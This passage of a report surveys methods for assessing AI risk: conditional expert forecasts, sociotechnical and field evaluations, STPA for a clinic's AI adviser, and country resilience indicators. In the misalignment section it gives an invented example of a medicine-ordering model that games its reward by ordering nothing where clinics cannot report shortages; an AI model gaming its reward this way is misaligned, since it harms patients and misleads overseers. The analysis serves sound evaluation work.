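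Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had passed the test, which allows a rough check. If passing made an epidemic five times as likely, their respondents' median forecast should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were different people, the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and some respondents may not have known about the result or may have assumed that safeguards would reduce the risk. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the test score means as much as the experts thought.

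Forecasts seem more reliable when the condition is closer to the harm. A forecaster told that novices can do the laboratory work has less to guess than one told only that a model can answer questions about it. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a future laboratory trial found that half of participants could complete the core tasks. The median answer was 1.3%, very close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The same institute ran both surveys and the tasks differ, so the match could be partly luck.

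Errors in predicting when a capability will arrive do more damage when people turn conditional forecasts into a forecast for a particular year. Suppose the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it. A government that gives the capability a 5% chance of arriving by next year would estimate next year's risk at 0.36% (0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.3%). If the capability is already here, the risk is 1.5%, about four times as high, even though both conditional estimates were correct. That government might also have delayed requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

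Defences also change over time. Halstead and Righetti expect new hacking capabilities to be most dangerous in the first weeks and months, before users have installed fixes. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as companies release new software they have already checked with AI. An estimate for 2026 may not apply if the same capability becomes widely available in 2031, when the software and the attackers' other tools will have changed.

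It will take a long time to find out whether the epidemic forecasts were right. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without one would hardly help us decide between the two forecasts. The worm forecasts are easier to test. If the yearly risk of a $10 billion worm is about 12%, the median expert's baseline, there is a 68% chance of three years without one. If it is 41%, the forecast for a world with the capability, the chance is about 21%.

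## Sociotechnical evaluation of users and organisations

Scenario models and forecasts rely on experts to judge what people will do with an AI model. Sociotechnical evaluation studies the people themselves, their organisations and the society around them. It also covers unintended harms, such as a patient believing a wrong answer or a busy employee approving a bad recommendation.

### One harm at three layers

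*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known framework, which divides evaluation into three layers. *Capability* evaluation tests the AI system and its parts. *Human interaction* evaluation studies what happens when people use the system, and *systemic impact* evaluation studies its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. The paper's worked example is misinformation, of which false medical advice is a simple case.

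At the capability layer, testers ask the system a large set of medical questions and count the false answers. They can also check whether it makes more mistakes in some languages than others. This measures how often the system gives bad advice, but not whether anyone follows it.

At the human interaction layer, researchers watch patients use the system. Patients may leave out a symptom, misread the answer, or ignore it and phone a doctor. The form of the answer matters too. In one experiment Weidinger and colleagues cite, people believed false information more readily in video than in text. Some effects, such as growing reliance on the system, may take months to appear, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises current tests for being static and assuming all users have the same experience.

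An invented example shows why the capability layer is not enough. System A gives false advice in 4% of its answers but words them tentatively, and patients follow 20% of the false advice. System B gives false advice in 2% of its answers but words them confidently, and patients follow 60% of it. For every 10,000 questions, patients act on 80 false answers from A and 120 from B, so B does more harm even though it is more accurate.

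The systemic layer concerns what happens when millions of people use the system. They might stop visiting clinics, or lose trust in health authorities that contradict the chatbot. Doctors across a country might all make the same mistake because they consult the same model. These effects depend on whether people have another source of advice they trust. To study them, researchers need methods suited to society-wide effects.

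Evaluators can work on the layers in any order, and the boundaries between them are gradual. Weidinger and colleagues expect model developers to do most of the capability testing, application developers to study their users, and governments and other outside groups to study effects on society.

### How many evaluations look beyond the model

In a review that ran to 10 October 2023, the DeepMind team found very few safety evaluations that went beyond capability. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) give the split as 85.6% capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The last two figures are sometimes swapped, as in CREST's *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks*. The count gives every published evaluation the same weight, whether it is an automated benchmark or a year of fieldwork, so it is a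 poor measure of how researchers divide their time or money.

Newer reviews don't update the split. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to 15 December 2023 and found the same gap in more than 200 evaluations, all in English. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources. They found developers' reporting sparse and often superficial, but deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 66% of 210 benchmarks did not specify the risks they were meant to uncover, but it covers only benchmarks, so it can't show how common other kinds of evaluation are. The 2023 figures are three years old, and the split may have changed.

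Even a capability test may not measure the system that people use. Benchmarks often reach a model through its programming interface, while most people use an app that may also search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that both the interface and web search affect the output. A hospital that relies on a benchmark score therefore can't be sure that its patients will get equally accurate answers, or that the same safeguards will work. Some benchmark developers recognise this problem. After interviewing five developers, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Between Rigor and Reality* that safety benchmarks need to be integrated with the settings where people use AI.

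### Turning a setting into things to measure

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way for organisations such as hospitals to decide what an AI evaluation should measure. The method, *context specification*, turns people's concerns about a setting into *constructs*, which are explicit definitions of the properties, behaviour or outcomes to be captured.

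The example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI in hiring. The tool ranks applicants for jobs controlling rail operations, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about each applicant. The jobs are critical to safety, and the recruiters work under time pressure across 20 regions.

The evaluation team first gathers facts about the setting, including who makes the decisions, how hiring works now, and which rules apply. It then interviews the people involved. An AI model can help by summarising policies and other documents, but somebody usually has to explain unwritten practices, such as the shortcuts staff take when busy. The team groups what it hears into constructs. For example, a manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes *productivity*, and a worry that staff are losing critical skills becomes *over-reliance*.

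Next the team works out how the tool could lead to each outcome. Holmes and colleagues call this a linking mechanism. For example, a ranking might sway recruiters because they are tired and read only the top names. A test of the ranking's accuracy would not detect this, so the team would have to observe recruiters or record which applications they open.

The results go into a document called a Context Brief. It matches each concern with a construct and some possible indicators, lists what the team doesn't know, and separates questions that testers can answer from the system's output from those that need observation on site. For a clinic with an AI adviser that answers patients' messages, part of the brief might look like this:

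| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice wrong? | Accuracy | Share of test answers that doctors judge unsafe | System output |
| Do patients put off urgent care? | Delayed care | Hours from first message to arrival at hospital | Clinic and hospital |
| Have nurses stopped checking? | Over-reliance | Share of planted errors that nurses catch in a drill | Clinic |
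| Does it serve some patients worse? | Fairness | Unsafe answers and delays, by patient's language | Both |

The rail example illustrates the process but contains no measurements, so it is not evidence that the process improves organisations' decisions. The brief also depends on who takes part. If the team interviews only managers and nurses, it may never hear from patients who found the adviser too confusing to use.

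### When the institution is not ready

Some AI systems work well in tests but then stall because the institution meant to use them can't support them. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two such projects in a large, unnamed national school system. All three authors work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education.

One project estimates children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team visited a school and had an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and fit its visits into the school calendar. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. The team chose not to roll it out faster because the training data covered too few kinds of school and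 pupil. The system also needed qualified staff to take referrals and a legal basis for sharing data related to pupils' health.

The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. It replaced an earlier idea that the team had to abandon for lack of data. The reading system is now in a limited pilot. Before any wider use, internal reviewers want limits on who can see a child's risk score, a comparison with the existing screening method, and a way to avoid stigmatising labels. They also want a referral process and a plan for keeping the project going when leadership changes.

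From these cases, Legara and colleagues derive five conditions to check before a rollout:

- The institution can approve the system and fit it into daily work.
- It can obtain and share suitable data.
- It has qualified people to review the system's output and act on it.
- It can pay for the system after the pilot ends.
- It has settled the legal questions, such as consent.

They don't add these conditions up into a score, since a high mark for funding can't make up for illegal data sharing. An institution might be ready for internal testing, a limited pilot or wider use, depending on which conditions it meets.

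These two cases cannot test the framework because it was developed from them. The researchers say that independent teams need to try it in other countries and sectors. Both cases also concern systems that needed official approval, so the delays may have protected children from a tool that was not ready. General-purpose chatbots don't need that approval, so a teacher can start using one on a phone even if the school has nobody to check its advice.

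### A field test with published results

NIST, the US standards institute, has tried testing the same applications in the laboratory and with ordinary users. In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each was designed to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan a trip.

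These harmless tasks stand in for more serious ones. A plot spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, and an invented train connection represents any falsehood that a system states confidently.

Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST gave it a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for the task as they might in ordinary life, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations. NIST combined their labels with the users' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) gives these example results:

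| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application with a different task, so NIST warns against comparing columns. Within a column, the scripted test gave the lowest of the three scores for the trip planner and the television guide, but the highest for the meal planner. An assessor who had only the scripted test would have underestimated the risk of the first two applications and overestimated that of the third. No simple correction, such as doubling every laboratory score, would turn these results into the field results.

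The scripts were very short, which may explain part of the difference. The script for the meal planner had eight prompts, which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Few real users would ask for all of these in one conversation.

Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field test of the meal planner, the risk score was 3.56 based on the annotators' labels and 2.03 based on the users' answers. The trip planner showed a similar gap, while users of the television guide reported more risk than the annotators did. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores need not match. Still, someone who has accepted false advice has no reason to report a problem, so evaluators who rely on satisfaction surveys could miss the false advice that users found most convincing.

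In the questionnaire, people said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST did not report checking whether they did. The pilot therefore covers the human interaction layer only up to the point where someone acts on the advice. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations of this kind.

### Finding the route to an accident in advance

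A field test can only reveal problems that occur while somebody is watching. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, analysts look for problems on paper beforehand. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep the system safe and how that control could fail.

Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The sensors register the vibration as touchdown, so the computer disables the thrusters in mid-air and the craft crashes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) argues that AI systems can fail in the same way, with every component working properly.

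Thomas (2020) sets out the method's four steps in an introduction for engineers. Suppose the clinic's AI adviser drafts replies to patients' messages and a nurse has to approve each draft before it goes out. About 320 messages arrive in an eight-hour day. A careful check takes three minutes, so one nurse can properly check only 160.

The analysts begin by defining the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is a patient's death or serious injury. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, whereas most AI risk assessments use the word to mean a source of danger. The clinic has two hazards: a patient who needs urgent care has been advised to stay at home, or has received no reply.

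Next they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what each controller finds out in return:

| Controller | What it controls | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Staffing and the target for reply times | Average reply time |
| Nurse | Whether each draft goes out, changes or stops | The patient's message and the draft |
| AI adviser | The wording of the draft | The patient's message and the nurse's edits |

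The last column already reveals a problem, because nobody at the clinic finds out what happened to the patient.

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has a standard set of possibilities, which for the nurse might be:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The nurse never opens a draft that tells a patient to go to hospital |
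| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The nurse approves a draft that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse approves the right advice four hours after the message arrived |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | After an error the nurse pauses the adviser, then restarts it before anyone has fixed the cause |

According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, timing and duration need particular attention with AI because an AI system can work much faster than the person controlling it. For example, an AI adviser can write in seconds what a nurse needs minutes to check.

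Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action would occur. The nurse might approve a bad draft because the last hundred were fine and the nurse never heard of any harm. The managers' target rewards quick replies, and they can't see how long each check takes. A correct reply might go out late because the nurse works through messages in order of arrival, so a message about chest pain can wait behind requests for repeat prescriptions. "Human error" would be a poor explanation for any of this, since a different nurse in the same job would face the same pressures.

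These explanations suggest requirements, for example that no message mentioning chest pain may wait more than ten minutes. The clinic could meet that requirement with software that sorts messages by urgency. But the software would be another controller and could mark an urgent message as routine. In the version of STPA in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), analysts therefore repeat the process after each change to the control structure.

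STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these accidents are. Touzet and colleagues class it as a way to build scenarios, so the numbers have to come from elsewhere. Suppose that 2% of the adviser's drafts are unsafe, and that a nurse catches 90% of these with a three-minute check but only 50% with a 90-second one. These figures are also invented:

| Staffing | Unsafe replies sent per day | Patients without a reply at closing time |
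|---|---|---|
| One nurse, three minutes per draft | 0.32 | 160 |
| One nurse, 90 seconds per draft | 3.2 | 0 |
| Two nurses, three minutes per draft | 0.64 | 0 |

With one nurse, the clinic can reduce one hazard only by increasing the other. Adding a second nurse cuts unsafe replies by 80% compared with the hurried nurse. To match this by improving only the model, the developer would have to reduce unsafe drafts from 2% to 0.4%.

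The analysis takes a lot of work and needs experts, which is partly why engineers have mainly used it in fields such as aviation. It has begun to spread to health care. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes its use for a robot that assists with breast screening.

### Should the organisation be the unit of assessment?

If staffing can matter as much as the model, assessing the model alone seems odd. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that risk assessments should cover the whole sociotechnical system, including the organisation that uses the AI. It proposes assessing AI by *use case*, meaning a particular use of AI for a particular purpose. US federal agencies already have to assess their use of AI in this way, under guidance that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration reissued.

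The essay compares model-centred safety work with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. That response focused on the broken levees and led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay argues that assessors should start from the harm and work back to every point where someone could prevent it, such as with a training course or a staffing rule. Starting from a dangerous capability leads them to look for solutions in the model. Static tests can also fall into this framing trap of evaluating the model in isolation.

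Often only the organisation using a model has the evidence needed to assess it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems, such as AI agents relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The clinic has the message logs and access to the nurses, which the developer lacks. But a clinic that assesses itself has an interest in a good result, so the essay recommends that outside experts take part.

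The main practical objection to these studies is that they are slow. NIST published its plan for the pilot in 2024 and the results in November 2025. Active Site's laboratory trial was much quicker, but new models still came out before it ended. By the time a field study is published, the organisation may have switched to a model the study didn't cover. Some findings, such as how many drafts a nurse can check in an hour, still apply after the model changes. Others may not, because people who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully.

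Results also apply mainly to the site where researchers collected them. Findings from a clinic with two nurses are weak evidence about a clinic with one, and assuming that they transfer is known as the portability trap. A popular model may have many thousands of organisations as customers, far too many to study one by one. Legara and colleagues suggest that evaluators can reuse the same questions at different institutions, even if the answers don't carry over. Evaluators could also choose sites that differ in one important respect, such as workload, and measure how much that difference affects the results. This would help a new clinic estimate its risk from its staffing, but each extra site adds months of negotiation over access.

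Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to assess. If researchers observe 300 uses of a system and see no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need to observe about three million uses without serious harm. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) observes that other fields developed their strict evaluation regimes in response to crises. Waiting for a crisis would be unacceptable if it could be an AI-assisted pandemic. STPA can identify how a disaster could happen even if it never has, but it doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is.

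Assessing organisations works best for accidents and over-reliance among people who are trying to use AI well, such as nurses at a clinic that agrees to let researchers watch them. Deliberate misuse is harder to assess this way. A criminal gang won't agree to be watched, and someone who downloads a model's weights to plan an attack needs no approval from anyone, so there may be no organisation to assess.

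## Measuring a country's institutions and economy

A criminal who downloads a model may not belong to any organisation that researchers can study, but researchers can still assess the country where an attack would happen. Governments and international bodies already publish extensive data on how well particular countries could withstand an attack, such as how many hospital beds they have and how much they could borrow after a disaster. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to turn such data into an assessment of a country's resilience to AI risks.

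### From concepts to indicators

Assessors first choose a risk, since a country can be ready for an epidemic but not for a cyberattack. They then look at the country's vulnerability to that risk, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term.

None of these can be measured directly, so assessors choose indicators to stand in for them. The framework's prototype includes these:

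| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that have had an incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Response teams; number of security professionals; how widely users install patches | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained first responders |
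| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning for health emergencies |

Some indicators apply to both risks, including national income, tax revenue as a share of GDP, and how much of the country's territory the government controls. The data can come from official statistics, existing indices, or questionnaires for officials and regional experts. Assessors can report the results as numbers or as labels such as "high readiness".

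The categories overlap. A hospital bed, for example, is both part of a country's background conditions and a resource for coping with an epidemic. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the categories neatly but been hard to measure. Their earlier abstract used a different set of categories (vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential), so the concepts are still changing.

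### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, where they knew the policy debate and expected to find public data. These are some of the results:

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Businesses with ten or more staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
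| Disease surveillance and reporting | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| Health supplies, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Oversight of research that could be misused | 50% | 2nd in the world |
| Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None given |

The trial pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, government cybersecurity, and training for chemical and biological attacks. It also found that Australia did not require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders.

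The cyber half of the assessment was weaker because of missing data. The Global Health Security Index publishes its component scores, so an assessor can see where a country's health security falls short. The researchers found no cybersecurity index with similarly useful detail. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. The Australian results also omit how widely users install patches, although the prototype lists it as an indicator. The researchers used the number of software developers on GitHub as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, although many of those developers do not work in security.

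Even with good data, nobody could have judged whether Australia was resilient enough, because no one has defined how much resilience is enough. Australia scored only 50% for research oversight, yet it ranked second in the world. A government can't tell from either figure whether that oversight would stop a dangerous experiment.

One way to set a standard is to start from a scenario. Suppose a city of a million people has Australia's 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, and 90% are already in use, leaving 250 free. If an outbreak sends 100 people a day to hospital and each stays ten days, the city will soon need 1,000 free beds. A city with the OECD average would also run out, because it would have only 460 free. Comparing countries with each other therefore can't show a shortage they all share.

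### Why a single score can mislead

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the Australian results into a total, because that would have required deciding how much each indicator matters, and there is little evidence to base that on. Suppose one country scores 90 for detecting outbreaks and 10 for medical stockpiles, while another scores 50 for both. With equal weights, the two countries tie. The first country leads by 63 to 50 if detection counts for two thirds of the total, but trails by 37 to 50 if stockpiles count for two thirds.

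Averaging a country's scores lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but a country that detects an epidemic on the first day may still lose many lives if it has no medicine. Several indicators can also measure the same thing. Rich countries tend to have more hospital beds and fewer infant deaths, so a score that combines both with national income partly counts wealth three times.

Some indicators can be signs of both higher and lower risk. About 97% of Australians are online, which gives attackers more targets but also lets warnings and security updates reach almost everyone. Low internet access does not mean that people are safe from AI. Ireri and colleagues note that AI-generated falsehoods can reach people without internet access through radio, text messages or word of mouth.

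Using an index for the wrong purpose can reverse the conclusion. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the index's 2023 scores as 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. A country that adopts AI quickly may have more systems that could fail or come under attack, so a developer who treats a high score as a sign of safety may underestimate the risk.

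The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern AI, from S (the highest) down to D, without giving country totals. Each grade has set conditions, so a country can't make up for a missing essential with points from elsewhere. For control over AI deployment, for example, a country can get an A or S only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. About a fifth of the countries have done so. This is a good way to separate working rules from unused ones, though it also marks down a country where no system has needed restricting.

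These grades can't replace an assessment of resilience. Only rules that mention AI count, so a country gets no credit for requiring hospitals to patch their software within a week, even though that might prevent more harm than a national AI strategy. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which puts countries with poor official websites at a disadvantage. The sample also includes only three countries in the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups, too few to say much about such countries in general.

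### How large a loss is a catastrophe?

A $200 billion loss that Britain could absorb would ruin Kenya, so Ireri and colleagues set their threshold for critical economic harm at 5% of a country's GDP. They chose a level low enough that the country could probably recover but high enough to exclude most ordinary losses.

They contrast this with two US state laws that use fixed sums. By their account, California's SB 53 covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act sets the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

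| | São Tomé and Príncipe | Kenya | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $822 million | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 5% of output | $41 million | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |
| $1 billion as a share of output | 122% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The $1 billion threshold in the state laws would be useless for São Tomé and Príncipe, which has the smallest economy in Africa, because the country could lose a whole year's output without reaching it. But for any economy larger than $20 billion, the proposed threshold of 5% of GDP is higher than $1 billion. A $3 billion loss in Kenya, for example, would count under the state laws but not under the proposal. The proposal is much more protective than the developers' thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars, but for most large African economies it is less protective than the state laws.

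A relative threshold can also exclude large losses in rich countries. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 5% threshold is about $1.5 trillion. A $1 trillion disaster there would not count, even if it ruined several cities. Ireri and colleagues wrote their definition for evaluations focused on Africa, where this problem does not arise, but they also want developers to adopt relative measures in their safety frameworks.

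A developer could solve this by using both a fixed sum and a share of GDP, and treating a loss as severe if it reaches either threshold. With thresholds of $200 billion and 5% of GDP, a loss would count as severe at $200 billion in the United States, $180 billion in Britain and $6.5 billion in Kenya. The fixed sum should apply to worldwide losses, because damage can spread across many countries without reaching 5% of GDP in any of them. For example, the NotPetya worm caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, which a national threshold could easily miss.

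Ireri and colleagues count a harm as a severe AI risk only if it crosses a threshold that it would not have crossed without AI. An attack in Kenya would qualify if AI raised its cost from $6 billion, which is below the threshold, to $7 billion, which is above it. A new $6 billion attack that AI made possible would not qualify, although AI would have added six times as much harm. Thresholds are useful for deciding which risks to study first, but an assessor comparing those risks still needs to know how much harm AI adds to each.

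The proposal keeps absolute numbers for deaths and grave injuries, with thresholds of thousands of people over months or hundreds within weeks. This is consistent with using a percentage for money, because a life should count the same in every country, while a dollar matters more to a poor country than to a rich one.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

A country can pass a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders but have no inspectors to enforce it. Ireri and colleagues argue that weak state capacity both makes harm more likely and limits what anyone can do about it. They suggest treating enforcement, consistency between regulations and coordination between agencies as explicit variables in System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They would also discount each safeguard by an "implementation probability", the chance that the state carries it out.

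They do not give a formula, but the two countries from the earlier example show how a discount might work. With the model available, yearly harm is $4 million in the well-defended country and $16 million in the poorly defended one. Suppose a patching programme would halve the harm in either place, and has a 90% chance of being carried out in the first country and a 30% chance in the second:

| | Well-defended country | Poorly defended country |
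|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving if carried out | $2 million | $8 million |
| Chance that it is carried out | 90% | 30% |
| Expected yearly saving | $1.8 million | $2.4 million |

The programme is still worth more in the poorly defended country, even after a heavy discount, so investing in safeguards in a weak state can be worthwhile. But $2.4 million is an average of two very different outcomes, and a developer relying on the programme should plan for the 70% chance that it saves nothing.

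Risk assessments should give less credit to safeguards that depend on several agencies. If five agencies must all act and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the safeguard has about a 33% chance of working, provided the chances are independent. They may not be, since one budget crisis could stop all five.

The discount should apply to rich countries too. In Australia, 85% of government bodies fell short of cybersecurity practices the government required. Past compliance with similar rules is probably the best available evidence for estimating the discount, and certainly better than a country's general reputation for good government.

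Designers can also choose safeguards that depend less on the state. Ireri and colleagues recommend systems that stay safe without constant human supervision. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the level the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. If an AI adviser is safe only when a nurse checks every reply, a clinic without enough nurses doesn't have that safeguard. Some developers acknowledge that governments also differ in capacity. Anthropic (2026), for example, wrote its policy recommendations mainly for the US federal government and encourages other governments to adapt them to their own capacity.

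### Pairing AI specialists with local experts

Few people know both what the next AI model will be able to do and how a particular country's police would respond to an attack. Ireri and colleagues therefore propose dividing the questions between AI specialists and local specialists. AI specialists would estimate how models' capabilities will change. Local specialists in biosecurity, public health and conflict would estimate how many people might misuse those capabilities, how skilled they are, and what would prevent the harm from spreading. Where a country has few such specialists, local research centres could provide some of the missing expertise.

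In the four-factor formula, local experts would supply most of the baseline. The uplift is harder to assign to one group because it depends on knowledge of both the model and the country. An AI specialist may know that a model writes convincing messages in Swahili, but a local expert is more likely to know whether Kenyan bank staff would act on them. The AI specialists should therefore start by describing the capability in concrete terms, so that local experts can estimate its effect. Otherwise each group may imagine a different model, as respondents to conditional forecasts sometimes do.

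Organisers of such exercises often test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. This may be difficult for questions about local conditions, because a country that keeps few records of attacks has few known answers to test experts on.

### Do local conditions create new kinds of misalignment?

So far the danger has come mainly from people misusing AI or from institutions failing to cope with it. A model can also be *misaligned*, meaning it pursues something its developers did not intend. Ireri and colleagues concluded that conditions in Africa could not produce forms of misalignment unique to the continent.

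Ireri and colleagues reached this conclusion by looking at the parts of a model's training. The mathematics that adjusts a model is the same everywhere, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its scoring system in any country. African developers also use the same model designs as everyone else. The data differ because languages, values and circumstances vary between places. But Ireri and colleagues see this as *distributional shift*, a mismatch between a model's training and the conditions it later meets. This mismatch can happen anywhere, and they think local conditions expose a fault that the model already had.

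Suppose a model that orders medicine for clinics was rewarded in training for keeping reported shortages low. In clinics with a steady internet connection, that is nearly the same as keeping the shelves full. But a clinic that is offline for days can't report shortages, so the model orders nothing and still scores well. The model had learned the wrong goal in training, but this became visible only where the connection was poor.

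The argument is convincing about mechanisms, though it depends partly on what counts as a new kind of misalignment. If all failures caused by unfamiliar conditions count as one kind, no country's conditions could produce a new one. Either way, testing models in languages with little training data, or over unreliable connections, can reveal faults that matter to users everywhere. The consequences still vary by country, because the same failed medicine order does more harm where the next pharmacy is a day's journey away.

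### Putting indicators into the formula

Country indicators could improve the four-factor estimate of expected harm if assessors knew which factor each one affects and by how much:

| Factor | Indicators that could adjust it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Presence of criminal or terrorist groups; government control of territory | How the number of active groups changes with law enforcement |
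| Attempts per actor | Chance of arrest; checks on buyers of DNA and equipment | Records of attempts, including failed ones, before and after a change in enforcement |
| Probability of success | Patching; compliance with security standards; DNA screening | Success rates against similar targets with different defences |
| Damage per success | Hospital beds; stockpiles; response teams; financial reserves | Losses and recovery times after similar attacks in different countries |

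One usable adjustment is for the share of hospitals that patch promptly. In the earlier invented example, attackers without AI succeed against 1% of hospitals that patch promptly and 4% of those that don't, and AI doubles both rates. If 70% of hospitals patch promptly, AI raises the overall success rate from 1.9% to 3.8%. If only 40% do, it raises the rate from 2.8% to 5.6%. With 2,000 attempts a year and each success costing $100,000, the marginal risk is $3.8 million a year in the first case and $5.6 million in the second.

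This calculation is possible because the indicator is a share of hospitals and we assumed a success rate for each group. It isn't possible with a score of 61.1% for health supplies, because there is no evidence of how many deaths each extra point prevents. Assessors would do better to collect a few indicators in natural units, such as days to install a patch, than dozens of index scores.

Even indicators in natural units can be ambiguous. Australian businesses report more cyber incidents than the OECD average, but this could mean they face more attacks, have weaker defences, or are better at noticing attacks. The first two explanations call for different adjustments, and the last calls for none. One intervention can also affect several factors at once. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio vaccination, which reduced both people's susceptibility and the threat from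 the virus.

Researchers also need to check whether countries with better indicators suffer less harm. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for companies. They adapted the framework to measure how companies that deploy AI agents affect society's resilience, and applied it to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They could not verify that Microsoft had put the measures it described into practice, so they suggest comparing companies' results with the number and severity of incidents involving their AI agents.

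Differences in reporting would complicate the same test for countries. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents in only about a quarter of the countries it assessed. Countries that record incidents carefully could look worse than those that don't, so researchers should begin with harms that are hard to hide, such as hospital closures. There may also be few results to study yet, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

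Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use country assessments to decide how readily a model should refuse risky requests. This would work best when the attacker and the victim are in the same country. But a criminal in a well-defended country can use a model to attack hospitals in a poorly defended one, so relaxing safeguards in the first country may harm people in the second. For cyberattacks, the developer therefore needs to consider the weakest targets its users can reach, wherever those users are.

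## Armed conflict as a condition of deployment

Country indicators describe conditions that usually change slowly, such as hospital beds and tax revenue, but a war can make the indicators badly wrong within weeks. War also adds armies and militias to the users of AI models, and most assessments leave them out.

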